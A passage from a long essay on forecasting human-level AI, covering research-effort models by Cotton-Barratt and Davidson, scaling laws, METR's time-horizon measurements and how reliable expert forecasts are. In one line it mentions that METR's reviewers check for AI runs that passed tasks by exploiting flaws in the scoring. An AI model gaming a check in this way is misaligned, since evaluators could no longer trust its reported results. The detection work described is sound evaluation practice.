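Boi Faltings told Hanson that programs that solve puzzles with many constraints had passed human level twenty years earlier. Henry Kautz thought they had been at human level then and had since passed it. From the first few answers, Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

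Language processing improved much faster than that. The most impressive system Hanson saw at the 2012 conference wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found 27 per cent of the sentences true, and 8 per cent both true and about something important. Models now describe videos routinely. Cardie's answer implied that language processing would reach human level around 2093, but within about ten years language models could translate, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. Progress in physical skills such as grasping has been slower.

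These results show two weaknesses in the method. It treats each field as a separate problem that needs its own long effort, but a single advance, the large language model, moved many fields forward at once. It also assumes a constant pace. If a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years but its pace doubles every ten years, it needs about 39 more years, not the 380 it would need at a constant pace. Hanson had a reason to assume a constant pace in 2012, because most of his early respondents had noticed no acceleration. From 2014 on, several of them reported that their fields had sped up.

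The answers also depend on whom one asks. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converted Hanson's replies into an estimate of 372 years from 2020. The same calculation on a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers gave 36 years, or 142 years for only those with at least twenty years in their subfield. Experienced researchers know their own field's history, but they may judge it by problems that newer methods avoid. According to AI Impacts, Hanson himself has argued that people lack a good sense of how much research human-level AI still needs.

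### What someone could have worked out in 2000

A careful forecaster in 2000 could have done most of the hardware arithmetic. Like Bostrom, the table starts from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 and assumes that computing speed doubles every twelve to eighteen months. His dates for the first two rows are up to two years later than the table's. In every row after the first two, the machine has to finish the whole computation in 100 days at full speed.

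| Standard | Computing needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's speed, Bostrom's lower estimate | 10^14 per second | 2004–2007 |
| Brain's speed, Bostrom's upper estimate | 10^17 per second | 2014–2022 |
| One human lifetime | 10^24 in total | 2014–2022 |
| One lifetime, with Cotra's allowance for inefficiency | 10^28 in total | 2027–2042 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 in total | 2049–2074 |
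| All of evolution | 10^41 in total | 2071–2107 |

The dates cover a century, and nothing known in 2000 could have shown which standard was right. The medium-horizon figure wasn't available then, because it relies on measurements of neural networks that researchers made in the 2010s. The arithmetic also leaves out better methods, which would have made the training dates earlier.

The forecaster could still have learned that a project relying on matching the brain's computing power was unlikely to succeed within a couple of years, because no supercomputer at the time reached even the lower estimate of the brain's speed. By the time-gained formula, buying ten times as much hardware would have brought any of these dates forward by 3.3 to 5 years.

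The value of hiring researchers was much harder to judge. The brain shows that a working design exists, and the genome suggests that its starting point can be compact, but neither shows how many researcher-years it takes to find one. Hanson's question comes closest to measuring that. Judging by the answers he collected in 2012, a funder who asked it in 2000 would probably have concluded that language, the field that went on to advance fastest, was still at least several decades from human level.

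## What follows for effort if the difficulty is unknown?

A funder who doesn't know the difficulty to within an order of magnitude can still estimate how much the chance of success rises with extra effort. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set out a simple way to do this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014).

### Equal chances for each order of magnitude

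Cotton-Barratt assumes that every problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that effort achieves nothing until the total reaches D, when the problem is solved. Giving every child a laptop would be hard, but planners could estimate the cost fairly well. For fusion power or superhuman AI, nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, he suggests treating a problem's difficulty as unknown in this sense if no tenfold range seems more than 30 per cent likely to contain D.

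Someone that ignorant has little reason to think a difficulty between 10,000 and 100,000 researcher-years more likely than one between 100,000 and a million. The simplest way to express this is to pick a lowest plausible difficulty, x, and a highest, y, and give every order of magnitude between them the same chance. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then the share of the range already covered, measured on a logarithmic scale:

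chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose the difficulty, D, is equally likely to fall in any of the six orders of magnitude between 1,000 and a billion researcher-years. Doubling the total effort covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it adds about 0.3/6, or 5 percentage points, to the chance that the total is enough to build human-level AI. The gain is the same whether the total rises from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years or from 100 million to 200 million.

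But the later doubling takes 100,000 times as much effort, so a fixed amount of extra effort helps most while the total is small. The table applies this to the donor from the first example, who pays for 400 extra researcher-years. It assumes that all the effort so far has failed, which rules out the lower difficulties and makes the remaining ones more likely.

| Researcher-years already spent | Chance that 400 more succeed | Chance that doubling the total succeeds |
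|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.34% | 6.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.043% | 7.5% |
| 1 million | 0.0058% | 10% |
| 100 million | 0.00017% | 30% |

The last column rises because the range stops at a billion, so each failure leaves a smaller range in which D could lie. For a version with no upper limit, Cotton-Barratt uses a Pareto distribution, in which one more unit of effort has about an α/z chance of success. Doubling the total effort then has the same chance of success however much has already failed, 50 per cent if α is 1 and 7 per cent if α is 0.1. He sees no obvious way to work out α by reasoning alone, and finds it easier to judge the width of a range. In both versions, the value of an extra researcher-year is roughly inversely proportional to the total already spent.

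How much time extra effort saves is a separate question from its chance of success, and depends on how many people are working when the problem is solved. The donor's gift saves four years if the field has only a hundred people at that point, but two weeks if it has grown to 10,000. Early effort still has an advantage because it contributes whenever the problem is solved, whereas late effort is wasted if the problem turns out to be easy, because it will already have been solved. But later researchers may have much better computers.

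Assuming that each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success works poorly when people know something about the size of the job. Nobody could vaccinate the world for $2 million, so doubling a budget of $1 million adds almost nothing to the chance of success. If there is also a slow method that is sure to work at a known cost, the chance jumps when the budget reaches that cost.

In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt extends the argument from one problem to a whole research field. If a field has 120 problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over six orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort on all of them solves about six more. The returns are then logarithmic in practice, not just in expectation. Searching through branching options can also have logarithmic returns. If every step offers ten choices, looking one step further ahead takes ten times the work. But *Better than logarithmic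 returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that returns can be worse than logarithmic. If a few lines of inquiry are far more promising than the rest and researchers pursue them first, progress eventually approaches a ceiling.

### Learning from failure

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applies a related method to human-level AI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Since then this person has heard only how much effort goes into AI each year, and that human-level AI doesn't exist yet. He asks how likely this person should think it is, at the end of 2020, that human-level AI will arrive by the end of 2036.

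He treats each unit of effort as a trial that might succeed. Every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is, so each failure is a reason to lower the estimate. If p is the chance given to the first trial, then after n failures the chance on the next one is

1 / (1/p + n).

Suppose a trial is a calendar year and p is 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364. The chance of failure in all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. This simplifies to 363/379, so the chance of success by the end of 2036 is 4.2 per cent.

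The best-known rule of this kind, Pierre-Simon Laplace's, sets p at 1/2. It gives a 20 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2036, but it would also have given a 91 per cent chance within the field's first ten years. Davidson wanted p to reflect how rarely ambitious projects succeed right away. He looked at eleven technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had pursued, which took a median of 75 years. He also considered how often new technologies have transformed work and how long mathematical conjectures used to stay open. He thought all of this evidence was weak, but he used it to choose a range for p of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. A p of 1/300 means a 25 per cent chance of success in the first century of trying.

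With these numbers, 64 years of failure matter less than people often suppose, because they reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, a fall of less than a fifth. Davidson concludes that past failures can't justify putting the chance by 2036 well below 5 per cent. Someone with an estimate that low must have expected, before anyone started, that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years.

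### Years, researchers or compute

If each trial is a calendar year, funding can't add trials, so the model gives the same date however much anyone spends. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other kinds of trial, which funding can speed up.

| One trial | Low | Central | High | Can funding add trials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | No |
| A 1% rise in all researcher-years so far | 2% | 8% | 15% | Yes |
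| A 1% rise in the compute of the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | Yes |

The estimated chance of human-level AI by 2036 is higher when effort is measured by researchers or compute, because both have grown unusually fast. Davidson estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for US research as a whole.

He treats each percentage increase as a trial, rather than each researcher-year. If each researcher-year were a trial, a growing field would run more trials each year, and nearly all the chance of success would fall within about twenty years. That would imply that people know the difficulty to within one or two orders of magnitude, which they don't.

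In the researcher version, Davidson treats 4.3 per cent growth in total researcher-years as equivalent to one calendar year of an ordinary field. At 11 per cent growth, each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years (ln 1.11 / ln 1.043). The years 1956 to 2020 then count as 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 years count as 40. If p, the chance of success in the first ordinary year, is 1/300, the chance of success by 2036 is 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8 per cent.

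Now suppose that the number of researchers had jumped tenfold at the start of 2021 and then grown by 11 per cent a year as before. By the end of 2036, total researcher-years would be 44 times their 2020 level instead of 5.3 times. That increase counts as 90 ordinary years (ln 44 / ln 1.043), so the chance of success by then would be 90 / (299 + 159 + 90), or 16 per cent, twice what it would be without the jump. The chance would reach 8 per cent in mid-2024, twelve and a half years sooner. If researchers get in one another's way as much as the chess data suggest (λ = 0.4), the chance by 2036 is about 14 per cent. If calendar years are used as trials, it stays at 4.2 per cent.

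Spending on compute has less effect in this model. Davidson guessed that one doubling of total researcher-years was worth about five doublings of compute. He based this on the AlexNet study that Cotra also used, which covered seven years in which total research effort roughly doubled. On that assumption, spending $100 billion instead of $100 million on the largest training run by 2036, a thousand times as much, raises the chance from 7 to 13 per cent.

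Compute has grown faster than he allowed for in the cheaper, $100 million case. Nesov estimates that the largest training run of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, twice what that case implied for 2036. If we measure trials by compute, AI research has gone through sixteen years' worth of them in six years.

Davidson's formula works badly if there is a credible upper limit on the difficulty, because it always leaves a substantial chance that the task takes enormously longer. For that case he gave each order of magnitude an equal chance, as Cotton-Barratt does. The range runs from 10^21 FLOP, roughly what a brain does in two weeks, to 10^41, the biological estimate for all of evolution. He left a 20 per cent chance that even 10^41 FLOP is not enough, so each of the twenty orders of magnitude gets 4 per cent.

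If runs of up to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP have not been enough, the chance of success for each remaining order of magnitude rises to 5.3 per cent. On this view, scaling up to ten times the compute of today's largest run has about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding. Ordinary growth in compute would provide the same increase in twenty months. The calculation counts only raw compute and leaves out better methods, which would speed up progress through either deliberate scaling or ordinary growth.

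### Objections and Davidson's replies

These results depend heavily on assumed numbers. With calendar years as trials, increasing p from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the chance of human-level AI by 2036 from 1.5 to 9 per cent. In Cotton-Barratt's version, widening the range from six orders of magnitude to twelve halves what each doubling adds to the chance of success, from 5 percentage points to 2.5.

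The start date matters less than one might expect. Counting could begin in 5000 BC, since people have wanted to automate work since ancient times. Treating every year since then as an equal trial gives a chance of only 0.2 per cent by 2036. Because technology changed far more slowly in the ancient world, Davidson also weighted the years by economic growth, population or technological progress. All the years before 1956 then counted for only 140 to 220 modern ones, and the chance with p at 1/300 was about 3 per cent. Starting in 2000, when a large project could first afford computing power comparable to the brain's, gives 4.8 per cent.

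Davidson handles the uncertainty by combining many versions and giving less weight to those that made success by now likely. He explains this with a button that has either an 80 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of making a sound, depending on a coin toss. If someone presses it once and hears nothing, the chance that it is the 80 per cent button falls from a half to about a sixth. Combining the versions this way, with some weight on human-level AI being impossible, he gets a central estimate of an 8 per cent chance that it arrives by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent. This makes the method consistent, but the initial weights are still his own judgement.

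Another objection is that research isn't a series of similar trials. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong post that explains the report visually, argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial", that its chance of success can't be given a sensible value, and that this chance has nothing to do with later trials. In real research, later work builds on earlier work, and nobody could have built human-level AI in 1957.

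Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic, but argues that they are only a convenient way to spread the chance of success over different amounts of effort. A trial can be a year or a month, provided p is adjusted to match. He also tested versions in which human-level AI needs several separate achievements. If the chance of success in the first century stays at 25 per cent, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2 per cent with one achievement to 5.4 per cent with two and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. This is because needing more achievements makes success less likely in the early years, so more of the 25 per cent falls in later years. He expects any other reasonable way of spreading the chance to change his results by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this is not conclusive.

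That reply works only for someone who doesn't know how many achievements remain. Suppose three independent ones are still missing after 64 years of work on each. Even with Laplace's optimistic p of 1/2, each has a 0.2 chance of being completed by 2036, so the chance of completing all three by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Evidence about what is left to do can therefore affect the forecast more than everything else in the model.

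Davidson left such evidence out on purpose. His imaginary person in isolation would treat 2026 as another year of failure, and would not know that AI now writes most of the code at a leading laboratory. He meant the result as a starting point, to be adjusted for observed progress. In 2021 this mostly meant lowering the probability that human-level AI would arrive soon. If we assume that it won't arrive before the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. Today, visible progress is a reason to raise the estimate, and it is much stronger evidence than the number of failed years.

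### When does such a project pay?

An investor also needs to know whether success would come soon enough to repay the cost. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, treat the investment as a "real option", the economists' term for a choice that an investor can profitably postpone. In their model, a company spends a constant amount on research each year, and at any moment it can launch what it has, stop, or carry on in the hope of something better.

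The profit it could earn by launching changes in sudden jumps. A breakthrough raises it, while a backlash, such as a technical dead end or a new regulation, lowers it. The company launches when the potential profit reaches a threshold that is proportional to everything it has spent so far, with interest. At a cost of C a year and an interest rate of r, spending after T years amounts to

I = (C/r) × (e^(rT) − 1).

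With interest at 5 per cent, a project that costs $1 billion a year will have cost $13 billion after ten years and $70 billion after thirty, so taking three times as long makes the required profit more than five times as high.

Whether the company can expect to reach the threshold depends on the average jump. Suppose six jumps in ten are breakthroughs that add $30 million to yearly profit, and the other four are backlashes that remove $20 million. The average jump then adds $10 million, and the expected wait is finite. If backlashes remove $45 million instead, the average jump is zero and the expected wait is infinite. More frequent or larger breakthroughs can bring the launch forward, but only if they outweigh the backlashes. A company may also launch sooner if the market is more promising, with a product that is less finished and perhaps less safe.

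Gries and Naudé conclude that human-level AI would take too long and cost too much for most private companies. They expected that if anyone built it, a government or a very large company such as Google or Alibaba would. Their model contains no estimate of the cost or of how often breakthroughs happen, so this conclusion rests mainly on their view that the task is slow and expensive. They were right about the expense, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which began as small laboratories, are now among the leaders with the help of large outside investors.

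The model is of little use to a donor who wants AI sooner, because in it, spending more each year only raises the threshold and doesn't make breakthroughs more frequent. The model also assumes that a company launches once and then stops its research. AI companies have instead sold a series of unfinished systems, using the income and the investment they attracted to pay for the next one. Partial progress, which Davidson's method doesn't count as evidence, has therefore helped fund further effort.

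## How much is known today about the difficulty that remains?

Developers can predict some effects of extra compute very accurately, and evaluators can compare AI with people on many kinds of task. But nobody knows what score corresponds to human-level AI, so we can't use either kind of measurement to work out how much more effort it requires.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model's prediction error, or loss, measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. The loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters and data, and a scaling law is a formula for that fall. DeepMind researchers published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

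loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The table starts with DeepMind's Chinchilla model and applies the formula to larger ones. Its last column gives the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token.

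| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 6 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 6 × 10^27 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 17.3% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 18.5% |

The compute in the third row is between four and five times Nesov's estimate for the largest training run of 2026. A developer who used that much could expect a loss of about 1.75 on similar text, but could not tell from the formula whether the model could design a chip or run a company.

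One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with hard thinking. Suppose a proof of 10,000 tokens depends on ten crucial ones. If a model gives each of those ten a 1 per cent chance instead of 50 per cent, it will almost never find the proof, but its average loss will be only 0.004 higher. Human performance doesn't provide a target either, because people are worse than even small language models at guessing the next token, as Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research found in 2022.

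Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to bridge the gap in 2023. They reasoned that the part of the loss above the 1.69 floor measures how quickly an ideal judge could tell a model's text from a person's. For Chinchilla that part is about 0.25, so the judge needs about nine tokens to be 90 per cent sure (ln 9 / 0.25). For the model in the third row, the judge needs about 35. A model whose output stayed indistinguishable from a person's over a whole research paper could presumably write research papers. This gives an upper limit on the difficulty, since a model might do excellent research in a style no person would use. The answer also depends heavily on the floor, which nobody can measure directly. The formula also doesn't cover training on problems with checkable answers, which has produced much of the progress since 2024.

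### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures tasks by how long people need for them, which is easier to interpret than a loss. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

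chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the AI's time horizon, and b measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. The horizon for 80 per cent success is shorter, at h × 4^(−1/b).

A horizon of two hours means that the AI succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks that take people two hours. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

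When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the rate METR first measured, they would have reached about six hours. METR had also noticed that the doubling time might have shortened to four months during 2024, and that rate gives almost exactly 27 hours. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

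The individual measurements are imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. At the latest rate of progress, that range spans more than a year. The models had become too good for the available tasks, and METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable on its old set of tasks. Preparing harder tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, which is over a year and a half for one full-time employee.

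### What extending the trend assumes

The table extends the trend from 27 hours in November 2026, at METR's latest rate and at its original one.

| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | spring 2030 | summer 2033 |

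To read a date for human-level AI from this table, a reader has to decide which row counts as human-level. Someone might argue that an AI able to do a month's work can do anything, because managers divide large projects into month-long pieces. Others would say that the hardest discoveries take years of thought that nobody can divide. Choosing a career's work instead of a month's makes the date later by under three years at the faster rate and by about five at the slower one.

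The table also assumes that progress continues at the same rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and saw no sign that methods, compute or data would become a major obstacle in the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident of this, and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the visit. Even if METR is right, only the first date in the table falls within those 12 months.

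The tasks must also resemble the rest of intellectual work, and METR's are mostly about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed a great deal, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. If the horizon in the weakest area is a thousandth of the horizon in software and doubles at the same rate, it is about ten doublings behind. Ten doublings take three years at 3.6 months each and almost six years at seven months each.

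In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He also notes that a program can score every task, that no task involves working with or against others, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. The objection to the sample matters less than it seems. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical experts would, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, and correcting this would delay each date in the table by one doubling time without changing the trend. The objection that the tasks are unrealistic is more serious, because AI could improve quickly on tidy tasks and slowly on untidy ones.

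This has happened with earlier tests. Language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most work, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone’s Misreading It*. The same article argued in May 2025 that METR's trend was little help in predicting when AI could replace most workers, but was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The second claim is weaker now because time horizons have since grown far beyond the original trend.

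### Checkable tasks and open-ended ones

The strongest evidence of AI's ability comes from fields where people or programs can check the answer. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in 2026 AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. The model could not simply have copied the answer, because no one had found it. Such results rule out the claim that AI can only rearrange what people already know. But most jobs lack the precise problem statement and standard of proof that mathematics provides.

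In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents by having them write research papers on AI, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Kapoor and his colleagues still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

METR's newest tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR’s Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models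 had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This was a single comparison, though, and most human researchers would also fail to match a particular successful paper on request.

Such a gap is to be expected from training that rewards answers a program can check, since it may take years to learn whether a research topic was a good choice. Epoch AI found that the three measures on which progress has sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth, on which models work without outside tools, showed no speed-up, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

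AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate also varied with the type of work. In October it was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

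Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives only a rough estimate, because they cover just two ranges of task length. OpenAI did not fit the curve itself.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50 per cent success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Horizon at 80 per cent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks. But it is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, and the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks but still failed many short ones, perhaps because some failures come from unclear instructions or missing background, which have little to do with a task's length.

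Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar result from more detailed data. He puts the 80 per cent horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If those ratios stayed fixed and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, AI would reach any given horizon on real work about a year and a half after reaching it on benchmarks. Naam argues that the ratios are growing, which would lengthen the delay.

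Part of the difference comes from who the AI is compared with. METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own researchers already know its code and can do the same task much faster. Naam cites an estimate that this alone could account for a factor of ten. Agents can also be very useful without being reliable. The median OpenAI researcher surveyed said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months.

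METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. This finding has the same weakness, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check and so may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the acceleration would carry over to open-ended work.

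### Is something missing from current methods?

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. If they are right, funding that buys only more compute will eventually stop producing results, and most of the remaining difficulty is in finding ideas that nobody has had yet.

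Since then the time horizons of the best models have grown from about an hour to more than a day of skilled work, and AI has solved mathematics problems that experts could not. The survey asked whether scaling would be enough to reach human-level AI, which is still unknown, but anyone who took it as a prediction that progress would soon stall was wrong. The question was also vague about what counted as a current approach. Developers have trained larger models since 2025, but they have also put far more compute into training on problems with checkable answers. A respondent could call that scaling an existing method or a new method, and so claim to have been right either way.

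Some sceptics name a specific ability that AI lacks, most often continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that this lack was the main reason companies could not use models like employees. A new employee may be of little use for months and then become valuable by learning how the company works. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each assignment with whatever notes someone gives it. METR's tests provide little evidence about this gap, because they compare the AI with people who are also new to the task.

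In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure what AI models still lacked. They divided general intelligence into ten abilities, gave each a weight of 10 per cent, and scored models against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The scores don't measure how much effort the remaining progress will take. Giving models long-term memory could take a few months of work or require a discovery as important as the transformer.

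One serious reply to such lists is that developers may be able to work around a missing ability, for instance by letting a model keep written notes, giving it much longer inputs, or training a new version every few months on what the old one experienced. This has some support, since agents already complete long projects with fixed parameters. Another serious reply is that an AI that automates most AI research might find the missing method itself, but that depends on open-ended research, which AI has so far done badly. Neither reply establishes how much effort continual learning will take, and no one has a scaling law for it.

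### How good are forecasts of the date?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of other people, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala did not find this surprising, because people develop expertise when they get quick feedback on their judgements, and someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years has to wait that long to find out whether they were right.

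Surveys aren't limited to people who chose to publish a date, but their results have been unstable. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061 as the median date by which machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys. One year of progress had not removed thirteen years of work, so much of the change must have come from researchers correcting their earlier views.

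The answers also depended on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be similar, but the median for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks. People with a definite idea of the remaining difficulty would not have been so sensitive to the wording.

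Forecasters who follow AI closely now give much earlier dates. In the spring of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace human programmers was mid-2028. By November he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within six months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. These are a few people who chose to speak publicly, so their dates are not comparable with the median of a large survey.

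Short-term forecasts can soon be checked against what happens. Ajeya Cotra, whose biological forecast had a median of about 2050, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January of that year. Within weeks she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her software engineering predictions already seemed much too conservative. By contrast, Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of tasks that AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100. Forecasters have therefore underestimated progress on benchmarks and, in at least one prominent case, greatly overestimated progress on the work that benchmarks are supposed to represent.

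### Does agreement mean that people know more?

Agreement between two forecasters adds evidence only if they could have been wrong independently. Suppose each of ten forecasters is typically wrong by five years. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their dates is typically wrong by about 1.6 years. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, because they use the same data and reasoning, the average is typically wrong by 4.5 years. But their dates will vary by only about two years, so the forecasts will look much more accurate than they are.

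The forecasts of November 2026 are probably correlated in this way. Many people moved their dates earlier after the same METR report, whose most important evidence they could not see. Mowshowitz complained that most of its contents should have changed their minds months before. Many also base their dates on METR's time horizons, so if success on checkable tasks is a poor guide to other work, all those dates are too early. *Mother Jones* notes that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small community, and that many of their premises are still disputed.

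Faster progress also narrows the range of forecast dates, as it did with Cotra's comparisons, without anyone learning more about the difficulty. If a forecaster is unsure whether human-level AI needs five or fifteen more doublings of the time horizon, the possible dates span almost six years if each doubling takes seven months, but only three years if each takes 3.6 months.

Still, some of the change reflects real knowledge. In 2012 a forecaster could reasonably doubt that AI would write large programs from plain English instructions within a few decades, and it now does so routinely. Forecasters still have to assume how far the remaining abilities lie behind the ones they can measure. Asking people on both sides to predict what agents will be able to do on specific open-ended projects in six months would be a better test than another survey. Judges would then assess the results without knowing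 which came from people.
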